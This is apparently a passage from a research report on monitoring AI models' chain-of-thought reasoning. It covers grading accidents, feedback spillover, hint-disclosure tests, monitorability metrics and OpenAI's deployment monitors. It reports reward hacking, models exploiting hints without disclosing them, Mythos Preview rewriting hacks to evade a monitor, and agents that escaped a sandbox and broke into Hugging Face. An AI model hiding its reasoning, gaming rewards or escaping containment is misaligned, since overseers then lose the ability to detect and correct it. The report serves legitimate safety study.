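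Some of the language models OpenAI had used as graders could read the reasoning as well as the rest of the transcript, and their scores contributed to the reward. The affected models included GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant.

| Model | How the reasoning entered the grading | Share of training affected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic's priorities were apparently unclear | Redwood gives no figure |
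| Claude Opus 4.6 | A technical error, mostly near the end of training | Under 0.01% of samples |
| Claude Mythos Preview | A separate error let reward code see the reasoning | About 8% of episodes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | The same error as in Mythos Preview | Anthropic gives no separate figures |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | A grader could read the reasoning | 1.5% of trajectories |
| GPT-5.4 Instant | A grader could read the reasoning | Redwood gives no figure |

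OpenAI concluded that the accident was unlikely to have substantially affected monitorability. Graders that could see the reasoning agreed with graders that couldn't about as often as two graders without access agreed with each other when their prompts differed slightly. OpenAI also tracked a monitorability score from Guan and colleagues, and it stayed fairly constant during the affected stages of training. OpenAI reran the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and again found no effect on the score, but it didn't rerun the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

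OpenAI also looked at experiments in which it had used reinforcement learning to put pressure on models' reasoning, for example to sound more confident. The amounts used were not enough to change the properties it examined. All but one of the experiments applied the pressure to more samples than the accident affected in any released model.

Redwood Research's reviewer mostly agreed and said the evidence removed 80% of the extra concern the accident would otherwise have raised about deploying these models. The main remaining concern was that the grading might have suppressed rare but important statements.

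Suppose a model mentions wanting power in 0.1% of the trajectories that the faulty grader scores, and the grader lowers the reward only for those. Because the faulty grader scores 1.5% of all trajectories, this affects 15 in every million (the review's figure is ten times higher, apparently because of a multiplication error). OpenAI's comparison of graders could easily miss this, because a slight change to the prompt might make two graders disagree 3% of the time anyway. The monitorability score would also miss it if the model's reasoning were otherwise unchanged.

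But reinforcement learning at this scale might involve so much text that even a tiny share is enough to teach the model to stop mentioning bad goals. The reviewer suggested that the whole run might have contained ten trillion tokens, in which case 15 in every million would be 150 million tokens. The experiments with confidence and similar properties don't rule this out, since a model may learn to stop mentioning bad goals much faster than it learns to sound confident.

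The reviewer estimated about a 3% chance that the grading had suppressed mentions of power-seeking or similar concerns. Even if it had, a monitor would probably still catch harmful actions that the model had to plan in writing. But researchers would have lost an early warning about the model's goals, and later models trained on its outputs could become misaligned too.

OpenAI's evidence is also more convincing to readers who trust the company. OpenAI treats the amount of reinforcement learning as commercially sensitive, so outsiders can't easily compare the accident with published experiments. Its staff told the reviewer that the power-seeking scenario was unlikely, but they couldn't share their reasons. The reviewer thought the report would look very reasonable to readers who gave OpenAI the benefit of the doubt, but wouldn't convince those who suspected it of choosing evidence selectively.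 OpenAI did add answers to Redwood's most important questions before publishing.

### How penalties on answers reach the reasoning

Hiding the reasoning from graders doesn't fully protect it. In July 2025, lukemarks, jacob_drori and colleagues showed in *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT (Research Note)* that penalising something in a model's output can also suppress it in the reasoning. They call this feedback spillover.

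Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind commented that the result had many caveats. The model could probably cheat with little or no reasoning, and the experiment used only one task, so the model might have learned tricks specific to it. A follow-up paper, *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, reports the same effect in three new settings and explains two ways it can happen.

Training that grades only the answer can still shape the reasoning, partly because the answer depends on the reasoning before it. Suppose a model that cheats on a coding task gets a reward of 1 for passing the tests, minus 1 if its answer mentions the cheat. Suppose also that its answer mentions the cheat 60% of the time when its reasoning discusses the cheat openly, and 10% of the time when its reasoning doesn't. The average reward is then 0.4 with open reasoning and 0.9 without it, so training favours reasoning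 that doesn't mention the cheat.

Let *T* be the part of the advantage that comes from the tests and *P* the part that comes from the penalty. Leaving aside clipping and the penalty for drifting from the reference model, the update for one run is proportional to

(*T* + *P*) ∇log *p*(*z* | *q*) + (*T* + *P*) ∇log *p*(*o* | *q*, *z*)

The symbol ∇ means the change to the parameters that most increases the quantity after it. The first term changes the reasoning and the second changes the answer. Because *P* appears in both, a penalty on the answer also affects the reasoning.

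*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the CoT*, a summary of the follow-up paper, describes a remedy called reward targeting, which removes *P* from the first term. In the coding example, open and silent reasoning would then each get a credit of 1 for passing the tests, so training would no longer favour silent reasoning.

The other cause of spillover is that the model uses the same parameters for its reasoning and its answer. If it learns not to mention cheating in its answers, it may stop mentioning it in its reasoning too. The proposed remedy, "mind & face", uses one model to write the reasoning and another to write the answer, so the penalty changes only the second model. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the CoT* reports that the remedies improved monitorability over ordinary training in two of the three settings, with equal or better performance on the tasks.

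Another possible source of pressure is the penalty that keeps a model close to a reference copy of itself. Golechha, Black and Bloom, at the UK AI Security Institute, told models about weaknesses in a coding environment and asked them not to exploit these, but the models learned to do so during reinforcement learning. A model trained with the penalty gave reasoning that did not match its cheating, while a model trained without it reasoned faithfully about its cheating. The reference copy may rarely write about cheating after an instruction not to cheat, so the penalty could discourage the model from writing about its cheating. This comparison involved only two runs, and the difference may not hold up in more.

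### When reasoning is also a message

The rule is easiest to follow when a model reasons privately and then gives an answer. Current models often work for long periods while exchanging messages with people, using tools and directing other AI systems. Pachocki writes that developers have to supervise many of these interactions, and that this blurs the boundary OpenAI is trying to preserve. He gives this as one reason OpenAI is less able to rely on CoT monitoring.

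Suppose a model divides a programming job among several agents and tells one of them, "The login test keeps failing, so change the expected value and move on." If this were a private thought, developers would want to leave it ungraded so that a monitor could find it. But an instruction to another agent is an action, and this one could damage the program. If the developer ignores it during training, the agents may learn to give each other bad instructions. Penalising it may teach the model to describe such plans less openly, and that habit could spill over into its private reasoning.

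The same problem arises when a model writes notes to itself in a file. The notes may serve as working memory, but saving them is also a tool call, and a developer might need to grade the contents.

In an appendix to Redwood Research's post about Anthropic, Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt guesses that Anthropic's models put significantly less of their reasoning into the chain of thought than OpenAI's do. He attributes this largely to Anthropic's training, which in effect optimises against the chain of thought. Anthropic's models don't distinguish strongly between thinking and output, and sometimes think in the output, so he expects training on outputs to affect both. He doesn't think the accidental grading was the main cause.

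### Inherited habits, repairs and shorter reasoning

A model can also pick up habits from its predecessors. Early in Mythos Preview's training, Anthropic used transcripts from older models, which had themselves learned from still older ones. Some of the earliest models had an incentive to minimise harmful content in their reasoning. Anthropic also selected some of the transcripts using filters that could read the reasoning. OpenAI also sometimes trains models on outputs from earlier ones. Redwood Research considers it very plausible that this inheritance, or spillover from outputs, affects monitorability more than the small amount of accidental grading did.

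Developers can also create pressure by acting on what a monitor finds. OpenAI warned in 2025 that fixing only the flagged tasks could favour cheats the monitor misses. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) extends this warning to misaligned behaviour in general, even if the monitor never affects rewards.

An experiment at Anthropic shows how a model can use repeated feedback to evade a monitor. The company took transcripts of reward hacking that its training monitor reliably detected, then asked Mythos Preview to rewrite them to be less noticeable. After one attempt, the monitor still rated every hack as severe. When the model could make up to 50 edits and read the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40% of the hacks were no longer rated severe. Anthropic considers this setup unrealistically adversarial because it doesn't train models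 against the monitor.

To limit this kind of pressure, when the monitor finds a problem, Anthropic staff build a simple separate test that reproduces it. They use that test to develop a fix, rather than repeatedly adjusting training until the monitor stops raising flags, and they draw the training data for the fix from yet another set of examples. This keeps the monitor a more independent check on whether the fix worked.

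Longer reasoning tends to improve results but costs more to generate, so developers have a strong incentive to penalise length. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to reason more briefly. Another language model rated each chain of thought from 0 to 4 on whether it contained all the reasoning needed for the answer and whether a person could understand it, and the two ratings were combined into one score. On graduate-level science questions, the average score fell from 3.79 to 3.62 after 100 training steps and to 3.48 after 200. The reasoning was still mostly readable, but 200 steps is a short training run.

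### Training models to be more open

Some researchers think the rule is too strict. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* tentatively argues that developers should be more willing to train on indirect measures of good behaviour, while accepting that this partly encourages misbehaviour the measures don't detect. Developers have to weigh the benefit against the loss of an independent check, which is greatest for those with few other ways to catch a misbehaving model.

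Anwar and colleagues try to improve the reasoning without using a monitor's verdicts. For each prompt, they sample several chains of thought, each followed by an output. They reward a chain if it makes its own output more predictable than the other chains do:

reward for chain *i* = (1 / length of *o*ᵢ) × [log *p*(*o*ᵢ | *q*, *z*ᵢ) − log(average of *p*(*o*ᵢ | *q*, *z*ₖ) over all sampled chains *z*ₖ)]

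Suppose there are four chains, and an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain and 0.1 after each of the others. The average is 0.275, so the part in square brackets is log(0.8 / 0.275), or about 1.07. If the output has a probability of 0.8 after every chain, this part is zero, because knowing the chain doesn't help predict the output.

A model could exploit this reward by inventing a private code that links certain phrases to certain outputs. To discourage this, Anwar and colleagues add a penalty for changing which outputs tend to follow a given chain of thought. They also concentrate the training on the least informative chains, so the model can't raise its score just by improving reasoning that is already clear.

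They tested the method on a small Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, which they had trained to cheat on programming tasks while evading a CoT monitor.

| Measure | Before | Reward alone | Reward and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that cheated | 86.3% | 10.7% | 26.6% |
| Attempts that solved the task properly | 11.2% | 20.7% | 48.6% |
| Cheating that the monitor caught | 1.4% | 54.5% | 37.4% |
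| Other attempts that the monitor wrongly flagged | 2.9% | 20.1% | 3.9% |

With both the reward and the penalty, the model cheated much less and solved more than four times as many tasks. The monitor caught far more of the remaining cheating with few extra false alarms, but still missed over 60% of it. On gpt-oss-120b, the method recovered 56.3% of the monitorability lost during the 200 steps of training for brevity on the science questions and kept 80.2% of the reduction in length.

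This training does put pressure on the chain of thought, because the reward depends on the content of the reasoning. Unlike OpenAI's penalty for bad thoughts, it doesn't show the model which statements a particular monitor will flag. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that no training objective can rule out a model learning to produce reasoning that looks open while keeping the ability to hide things selectively.

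## Measuring how much the reasoning reveals

Developers need a way to measure what a model's reasoning reveals before they can tell whether training has made that reasoning less useful to a monitor. Researchers started by trying the planted-cue test that Turpin and colleagues had used on prompted models in 2023, and the results on reasoning models were discouraging.

### Hints that models used without saying so

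In April 2025 Anthropic published results from a test in which its researchers asked its Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. In one case, Claude answered D to the plain question, then switched to C when the researchers added made-up metadata that gave C as the answer. Claude's reasoning never mentioned relying on the metadata.

Some of the other hints were equally innocuous, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favoured answer A. Others were more worrying, such as a message telling the model that it had gained unauthorized access to the system. The message gave the answer and left the model to decide whether to use it. Some hints pointed to the right answer, and others were deliberately wrong.

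On average across the types of hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used one, and R1 did so in 39%. The order reversed for the more worrying group of hints, with Claude at 41% and R1 at 19%. An average over many kinds of hint is therefore a poor guide to what a model will disclose about one particular kind of misconduct.

The models wrote substantially longer chains of thought, on average, when they omitted the hint than when they mentioned it, so they weren't leaving it out to save space. They also tended to disclose less when the question was harder.

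Anthropic thought that reinforcement learning on difficult mathematics and coding problems might teach a model to rely more on its chain of thought, and so to write down more of what influenced its answers. When it trained an earlier version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet with outcome rewards, the disclosure rate at first rose by 63% relative to its starting point on one set of exam questions and by 41% on another. The rate then levelled off at 28% on the first set and 20% on the second, despite much more training.

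In the last experiment, the researchers rewarded the model for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. The model learned to exploit the hints on more than 99% of prompts. In over half of the test environments, it mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. In Anthropic's example, a medical question about which of four things increases cancer risk came with a hint pointing to fish. The model wrote a long case for fish, the wrong answer, without mentioning the hint.

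A month earlier, OpenAI had described a model that wrote "Let's hack" before cheating on coding tasks. The results may differ because cheating on those tasks took more work. Skipping a project's tests requires finding the right file and changing it, while exploiting a hint only requires copying a letter. Anthropic acknowledged that its questions were too easy to require a chain of thought, and that a model might have to reveal its reasons on harder tasks. It also noted that the study covered only two companies' models and used quizzes with planted hints, which are unlike most real work.

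### Clues that take some working out

Two groups soon tested whether models reveal more when they need written reasoning to complete a task. In July 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind, led by Scott Emmons, published *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*. The study found that tasks requiring genuine multi-step computation make models easier to monitor, according to the summary in *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026).

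A month later, METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* quantified a similar claim. METR suggested treating the chain of thought as a scratchpad rather than as the model's account of itself. A scratchpad doesn't have to record everything, but it should contain any reasoning the model needed to write down.

METR first repeated Anthropic's test on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and got the same result, within the margin of error. It then replaced the multiple-choice questions with hard mathematics problems whose whole-number answers were difficult to guess. For each model, METR kept only the problems the model got wrong in all ten attempts. If the model then solved one after seeing a clue, it had almost certainly used the clue.

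METR also wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. One was a note from a programming project that gave the answer as 4,002 plus the number of characters in a Latin phrase. The phrase has 54 characters, so the answer is 4,056. Another was an email exchange about a donkey that bites 3 inches off a piece of pasta and leaves 8. One email contains an instruction to add 4 to the puzzle's solution of 11, which gives 15.

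METR tested whether a model needed to write out its reasoning to understand a clue by asking for the clue's answer with no reasoning allowed, then estimating the probability the model gave to the right answer. It counted a clue as trivial if that probability was at least 99%, and as requiring a chain of thought if it was 1% or less. All three kinds of clue METR had copied from Anthropic were trivial for every model it tested.

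METR examined 21,272 runs in which the model needed its chain of thought to use the clue. Only three were plausible cases of the model neither showing its working nor mentioning the clue, and METR thought it might have mislabelled even those.

This result depends on a generous definition of faithfulness. Suppose the clue is "7 + 8 * 2" and the model writes that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2, then adds 7 to 16 and answers 23. This is faithful under METR's "relaxed" definition because every major step is there, but not under its "strict" definition, because the model gives a false account of where the numbers came from. By the strict definition, models were not reliably faithful even with complex clues.

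A monitor may not need the model to admit that it used a clue, however. METR gave OpenAI's o3 the problem, the model's reasoning and its answer, but not the clue, and asked whether the model had really solved the problem. This detector caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and cleared 96.2% of those that didn't. It still caught about 99% when the clue was trivial, although models often failed to mention such clues. This is probably because a model's reasoning looks odd when it reaches the right answer to a problem it can't solve.

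These rates are excellent for an experiment, but a detector with them would still raise many false alarms in ordinary use. If a model misbehaved in 1% of its runs, the detector would flag 3.8% of the harmless runs, and only about 21% of its flags would be right.

METR also had trouble getting the models to cheat. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of the clues more than 85% of the time and tried to solve the problem instead. METR wrote a rather unnatural prompt to make the models use the clues, which it acknowledges may also have made them mention the clues more often. The findings held up against modest attempts to make the models conceal what they were doing.

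Anthropic found less disclosure on harder questions, while METR found more with harder hints, but these findings are compatible. When the question is hard and the hint is easy, the hint is very useful to the model and takes little written reasoning to use. When the hint itself is hard, the model has to work it out in its chain of thought. The important factor for a monitor is therefore how much reasoning the misbehaviour itself takes. Disclosure isn't certain even when the misbehaviour requires written reasoning, and *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) challenges the idea that this requirement is enough.

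### A common score

Hints test only one kind of influence on a model. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) introduced 13 evaluations covering 24 environments, so that researchers could compare models and track one model through training. The evaluations fall into three types.

| Type of test | What the researchers do | What the monitor has to work out |
|---|---|---|
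| Intervention | Change the model's situation, for example by adding a hint | Whether the change affected what the model did |
| Process | Choose problems with few valid solutions, which experts list in advance | Which solution the model used |
| Outcome-property | Choose tasks where they can check a property of the result, such as whether the model cheated | Whether the result has that property |

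Anthropic's hint study was an intervention test. In a process test, researchers might give the model a mathematics problem solvable only with certain theorems, then ask the monitor which of them the model applied. This works even if the model never misbehaves. An outcome-property test comes closest to a monitor's everyday job, since the monitor looks for something like cheating, but it requires a model that sometimes cheats and a reliable, independent way to detect when it does.

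OpenAI ran the tests with monitors that saw only the chain of thought, only the actions, or everything, and access to the reasoning helped in almost every setting. OpenAI's models were fairly easy to monitor overall, but did very poorly on one test of sycophancy, or agreeing with users to please them. That test used Scruples, a collection of everyday ethical dilemmas.

To score a monitor, OpenAI uses a measure called g-mean²:

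g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

The true positive rate is the monitor's recall, and the true negative rate is 1 minus its false-positive rate. A monitor that catches 80% of cheating and clears 90% of honest runs scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. One that flags everything catches all the cheating but clears no honest runs, so it scores 1 × 0 = 0. One that flags nothing also scores 0, even though it would be right 99% of the time if only 1% of runs involved cheating.

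A monitor that ignores the reasoning and flags runs at random with probability *p* scores *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 when *p* is one half. A score of 0.3 is therefore weak, although a monitor that seldom flags anything can score well below 0.25.

Because g-mean² uses only a monitor's recall and false-positive rate, it doesn't depend on how common misbehaviour is. That makes it useful for comparing models that cheat at different rates, but it doesn't show what share of flags are false alarms. A monitor with 90% recall and a 2% false-positive rate scores 0.9 × 0.98 = 0.882 even when misbehaviour is so rare that nearly all its flags are wrong. A developer needs g-mean² to see whether a model is becoming harder to monitor, and an estimate of how often the model misbehaves to decide whether people can handle the flags.

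### Separating an effect from chance

In an intervention test, researchers also have to establish that the intervention had an effect. Suppose a model chooses answer C in 6 of 30 attempts without a hint and in 21 of 30 with one. The rate of C answers rises from 0.2 to 0.7, an effect of 0.5. The hint therefore accounts for about 71% of the C answers given with it (0.5 / 0.7). The model would probably have given the rest anyway, so they contain no influence for the monitor to detect.

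OpenAI originally kept every problem on which the intervention seemed to increase the behaviour at all. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* that this was a mistake, because a hint with no real effect will still look effective on about half of the problems by chance. The monitor's score then drops when it fails to detect an influence that never existed.

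A stricter rule would keep only problems where the measured effect is large compared with its likely error. But if researchers use the same samples to choose the problems and to measure the effects, they will favour problems where chance exaggerated the effect. Guan and colleagues avoid this by splitting the samples. They use 60% of them (18 of the 30 on each side) to decide whether to keep a problem and the other 12 to calculate its score. A problem passes if

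measured effect > 1.96 × standard error of the effect

If the model picks C in 3 of 18 attempts without the hint and 5 of 18 with it, the effect is 0.11 and the standard error is about 0.14, so the problem fails. If it picks C in 12 of 18 attempts with the hint, the effect is 0.5, or about 3.5 standard errors, and the problem passes. Some problems where the hint did nothing may still pass by chance, but chance no longer inflates the effect in the samples that count towards the score.

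The correction changed one of OpenAI's results on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it can. The monitorability score had appeared to fall late in a large reinforcement learning run, as if the model were learning to hide its sandbagging. When the researchers read the samples, they found that many of the wrong answers were ordinary mistakes, and often differed from the wrong answer the hint had suggested. Under the new rule, too few problems passed after about step 600 for OpenAI to report a score.

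This difficulty will probably become more common. If training makes models better behaved, tests that depend on misbehaviour will have fewer positive cases. OpenAI suggests relying more on tests of harmless behaviour, but it doesn't know how well these tests predict whether a monitor would catch something serious.

On 23 April 2026, OpenAI released most of the datasets, the code for the score and the new filtering method, so that other developers could report results in the same way. It held back tests that use private or restricted data. It also added the full evaluation results to the system cards for o3, GPT-5 Thinking, GPT-5.2 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Thinking, and promised to do the same for future frontier reasoning models. Korbak and colleagues had asked for this kind of standard test and public reporting in July 2025.

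### Reasoning length and model size

OpenAI found that models generally became easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer, while Anthropic found that chains omitting a hint were longer than those mentioning it. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because the companies made different comparisons. OpenAI varied how much effort a model put into its reasoning, whereas Anthropic compared chains whose length the model had chosen. In Anthropic's comparison, difficult questions may have led to both longer chains and less disclosure.

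Model size also matters, because a larger model does more computation for each token and so may be able to do more of its thinking internally. OpenAI tested this by training a family of models whose pretraining computing power varied by a factor of about 100. It gave each model the same reinforcement learning tasks, ran it at several levels of reasoning effort, and then compared models that performed about equally well on mathematics, science and programming.

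OpenAI found that a developer planning to run a large model at low reasoning effort could often use a smaller one at higher effort instead. The smaller model would be about as capable and easier to monitor, but it would need more computation because it would write many more tokens. OpenAI calls this extra computation a "monitorability tax". Customers might also wait longer for an answer, but the comparison did not account for this. The exact size of the tax is uncertain because OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized model's results differed greatly from the pattern in the others.

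A developer can also improve the monitor. More capable monitors did better at reading GPT-5 Thinking's reasoning, and reasoning models did better as monitors when OpenAI let them reason for longer. When they monitored o4-mini, longer reasoning helped more if they could see its chain of thought than if they saw only its actions and answers.

Another option is to ask the model about a run it has just finished. OpenAI kept the original reasoning and added a question such as "Did you do something sketchy?" The model then wrote more reasoning and an answer. Monitors that read the new reasoning did better, especially when the model had originally put in little effort. Monitors that saw only the new answer improved less, so the models were more open in their reasoning than in what they told the user. These experiments were preliminary, but one advantage of the method is that developers can save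 it for suspicious cases.

### What reinforcement learning does to the score

Monitorability rose early in two of OpenAI's large reinforcement learning runs and then changed little. Anthropic's disclosure rates had followed a similar pattern but levelled off much lower. OpenAI warned that two runs could not rule out a decline with much more training.

Xiong and colleagues studied this pattern on a smaller scale. They used GRPO to train two open models, with 1.5 billion and 4 billion parameters, and rewarded correct answers and format. They trained on mathematics, programming, science and instruction-following problems, which required the model to meet stated constraints, both separately and together. The table shows how the g-mean² score changed, averaged over both models and several groups of tests.

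| Training problems | Best gain in the first 300 steps | Further change by step 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | +0.17 | +0.03 |
| All four kinds | +0.15 | +0.09 |
| All except instruction following | +0.12 | +0.05 |
| Programming | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Mathematics | +0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | +0.06 | 0.00 |

The early figures may be slightly too high, because Xiong and colleagues took the highest score in the first 300 steps, and chance tends to inflate the highest of several scores. Still, the choice of problems clearly mattered. Training the 4-billion-parameter model on science even made it slightly harder to monitor on science questions and much harder to monitor on programming questions.

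Adding instruction-following problems after other training also seemed to help. The 4-billion-parameter model scored at most 0.542 when trained on everything except instruction following. It reached 0.639 with 600 steps of that training followed by 600 steps of instruction following. This schedule involved more training in total, but the model also reached 0.633 with 800 steps on a mix of all four kinds of problem, so the instruction-following problems probably account for some of the gain.

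Models did not reliably become easier to monitor as they got better at the tasks, and on some tests capability and monitorability moved in opposite directions. Although both scores rose early in training, a developer can't assume that a more capable version of a model will be easier to monitor.

Xiong and colleagues also looked for an explanation in the models' attention weights, which govern how much a transformer draws on each earlier token. As monitorability increased, the models tended to put more attention on the prompt, both while reasoning and while answering, and less on the reasoning while answering.

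Attention weights don't show what caused an answer, but this pattern raises a doubt about hint tests. A model could mention hints more often because it attends more to the whole prompt, even though its answers depend no more on its reasoning than before. Its score would then rise without the model becoming easier to monitor in other situations.

To check this, Xiong and colleagues changed the conclusion at the end of a chain of thought and recorded whether the final answer changed to match. For the 4-billion-parameter model, this measure mostly agreed with g-mean². For the smaller model, the two agreed much less consistently outside mathematics.

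Xiong and colleagues also varied the length and difficulty of the training, using mathematics problems and the smaller model. The average score was 0.36 with a limit of 4,096 tokens per response and 0.29 with a limit of 8,192. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's result on longer reasoning, because OpenAI varied how long finished models reasoned, while Xiong and colleagues varied how much a model could write during training. Their result suggests that limiting length isn't always harmful, despite the concern that it makes models skip important steps.

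Training on hard problems reduced the average score to 0.21, compared with 0.39 for training on easy ones. Xiong and colleagues suspect that the model rarely solved the hard problems correctly, so it received too little reward to develop consistent ways of reasoning. When they varied the difficulty of the test questions instead, both models were harder to monitor on the more difficult ones, as Anthropic had found. Several scores in these experiments are close to 0.25, which a monitor could get by guessing. Results from models this small also may not apply to the largest ones.

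### Testing control over the reasoning

These tests all measure what a model's normal reasoning reveals. CoT-Control, which OpenAI released in March 2026, measures CoT controllability instead.

CoT-Control contains more than 13,000 tasks. Each takes a problem from an existing test, in a subject such as science, tool use or software repair, and adds an instruction about how to write the reasoning. The instruction might be to write entirely in lowercase, end every sentence with a particular word, or avoid certain words relevant to the problem. The score is the share of chains of thought that follow the instruction.

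Suppose a model has to solve a chemistry problem without writing "carbon" in its reasoning. It fails if it writes the word while working out the reaction, even if it can easily keep the word out of its answer. That kind of failure helps monitoring, because the model could not keep a relevant idea out of its reasoning even when it was free to focus on doing so.

OpenAI tested 13 reasoning models, and the frontier models scored between 0.1% and 15.4%. The models often understood the instruction. Some noted in their reasoning that they were breaking it, then continued to do so.

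In two families of open-weight models, larger models had somewhat more control, although the difference shrank among the largest. Models had less control when they reasoned for longer. OpenAI followed OLMo-3, a 7-billion-parameter open model, through reinforcement learning on mathematics, and the model's score fell by more than a factor of ten. Telling models that someone was monitoring or evaluating them raised their scores slightly. OpenAI searched for prompts that would raise them further, but the improvements carried over poorly to new types of instruction.

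OpenAI doesn't know why the scores were so low. One possibility is that outcome rewards give a model no credit for following instructions inside its reasoning, so it either doesn't learn to follow them there or loses the ability. That would fit the OLMo-3 result, but not OpenAI's later finding that some reinforcement learning increases control. OpenAI began reporting the score in system cards with GPT-5.4 Thinking, as an early warning.

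A model with a low CoT-Control score may still leave out what a monitor needs to know. In Anthropic's study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet left out three-quarters of the hints it used, although nobody had told it to hide them. A model may not need any control over its reasoning to leave out something it never needed to write down. CoT-Control is more relevant to plans that the model has to reason through and would need to disguise as it went. Even for those plans, following a request about lowercase letters is only a rough substitute for trying to conceal harmful goals, and OpenAI acknowledges that the tests could overestimate or underestimate the danger.

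### Reasoning as explanation and reasoning as evidence

Some researchers object to treating the chain of thought as an explanation of the model's computation. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue that a chain of thought is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability, where interpretability means understanding how a model reaches its results. They hold that a faithful explanation must be sound, include the important causes and affect the conclusion. A step doesn't explain the answer if replacing it with its opposite leaves the answer unchanged.

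They give examples of written reasoning that fails these conditions. A model may calculate the longest side of a triangle as 16, then use the correct value of 13 a few lines later without acknowledging the mistake, so something outside the text must have corrected it. In another case, researchers examining the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59 found that it combined an addition procedure with something like a lookup table for sums of roughly that size. When asked how it had got the answer, it described a different method.

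Barez and colleagues think this mismatch comes partly from the design of transformers, which process many things in parallel, while text presents one step at a time. They are particularly concerned about people who rely on the explanations. A doctor who reads a convincing explanation may trust a diagnosis that the model reached for some other reason. They estimated that 244 of 1,000 recent papers involving chains of thought treated them as a way to interpret a model. The share was higher among medical papers (16 of 42) and papers on autonomous systems (17 of 27).

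Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava reply in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that critics often mistake incomplete explanations for unfaithful ones. Any short account of a parallel computation has to leave things out, so omitting a hint doesn't prove that the rest of the account is false. They first ran hint tests on three small chat models and found, as others had, that the models failed to mention the hint at least 80% of the time when it changed their answer. They then applied other tests to the same chains of thought.

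In one of these tests, researchers train the model to forget a single reasoning step and check whether its answer changes. For one model, at least half of the supposedly unfaithful chains they could test contained a step that changed the answer when forgotten. The standard is lenient, since one such step is enough to count the whole chain as faithful.

Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many chains for each question and calculated the chance that at least one mentioned the hint. With 16 chains and a hint attributed to a professor, that chance reached nearly 90% for one model but stayed below 50% for the other two. They interpret the increase as evidence that the shorter accounts were incomplete. But a model that mentioned the hint only 13% of the time on every question would also reach about 89% with 16 chains (1 − 0.87¹⁶), and a monitor that read one chain would usually find no mention of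 the hint. When the hint was metadata or a black square marking an answer, sampling more chains made little difference.

Zaman and Srivastava found that a hint can influence a model's answer through its chain of thought even when the chain never mentions the hint. Suppose a professor's suggestion leads a model to write a one-sided argument for option C without mentioning the professor. If the model still prefers C when it reads that argument without the hint, some of the hint's influence must have passed through the text. The reasoning was therefore more than a justification written after the answer was settled. This supports treating the chain of thought as a partial explanation, but it doesn't help a monitor detect that the model relied on the professor.

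Guan and colleagues reply instead that a monitor doesn't need a complete explanation if it can answer the question it was given. In their example, a model doing a long multiplication uses the fact that 2 × 2 = 4 without writing it down. The reasoning is not fully faithful to the computation, but a monitor that can supply the same fact can still follow it. They argue that complete faithfulness is too strict a requirement for a safeguard and may be impossible to measure, so OpenAI cares about it only where it affects monitorability.

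This answers the objection for a developer trying to detect a particular kind of cheating, since the developer can test the monitor on known cases and count its mistakes. It doesn't help the doctor, who wants to know why the model suggested a diagnosis and has no such test. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) calls for separate evidence of each property. A high g-mean² score can support a claim that a monitor catches a certain behaviour, but it can't establish that the model's stated reasons are its real ones.

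## Monitoring in daily use, inside and outside the developers

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it also began checking the model's reasoning in customers' work. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a monitor for runs in which the model uses tools, where a bad decision can delete files or transmit data. OpenAI based the monitor on a system it already used for its own staff and experiments, which it had expanded considerably after a serious failure that summer.

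In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI said that its chain-of-thought monitoring had until then concentrated on employees' coding agents rather than on research work. The agents responsible were taking a cybersecurity test, so OpenAI was monitoring their work less closely.

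### Which runs OpenAI monitors

| Where the model runs | Before the break-in | With Astra, September 2026 | After a serious flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' coding agents | The main focus | All runs that use tools | OpenAI alerts its staff |
| Training | Many large reinforcement learning runs | All runs that use tools | Staff can stop the run |
| Evaluations | Not a focus | All runs that use tools | Staff can stop the run |
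| Customers' use | Not yet in place | Tool use in Codex, ChatGPT and the main API | The system can pause or end the conversation |

In all four settings, the monitor reads the reasoning along with the model's inputs, actions and outputs. OpenAI required monitoring for any internal use of Astra with tools, and paused work that did not meet the new safeguards until it complied. Astra also had to pass alignment tests and go through a period of restricted use before employees could use it widely as a coding agent.

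The monitor looks for deception, cheating, data theft, sabotage, destructive actions and attempts to get around security. OpenAI now sorts the monitor's findings into 11 categories, up from six. A separate system looks for people misusing the model, for example to develop a weapon. One system may flag a conversation that the other does not, because a model can overstep the instructions of a user with harmless aims or carry out a harmful request exactly as instructed.

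### Ranking the flags

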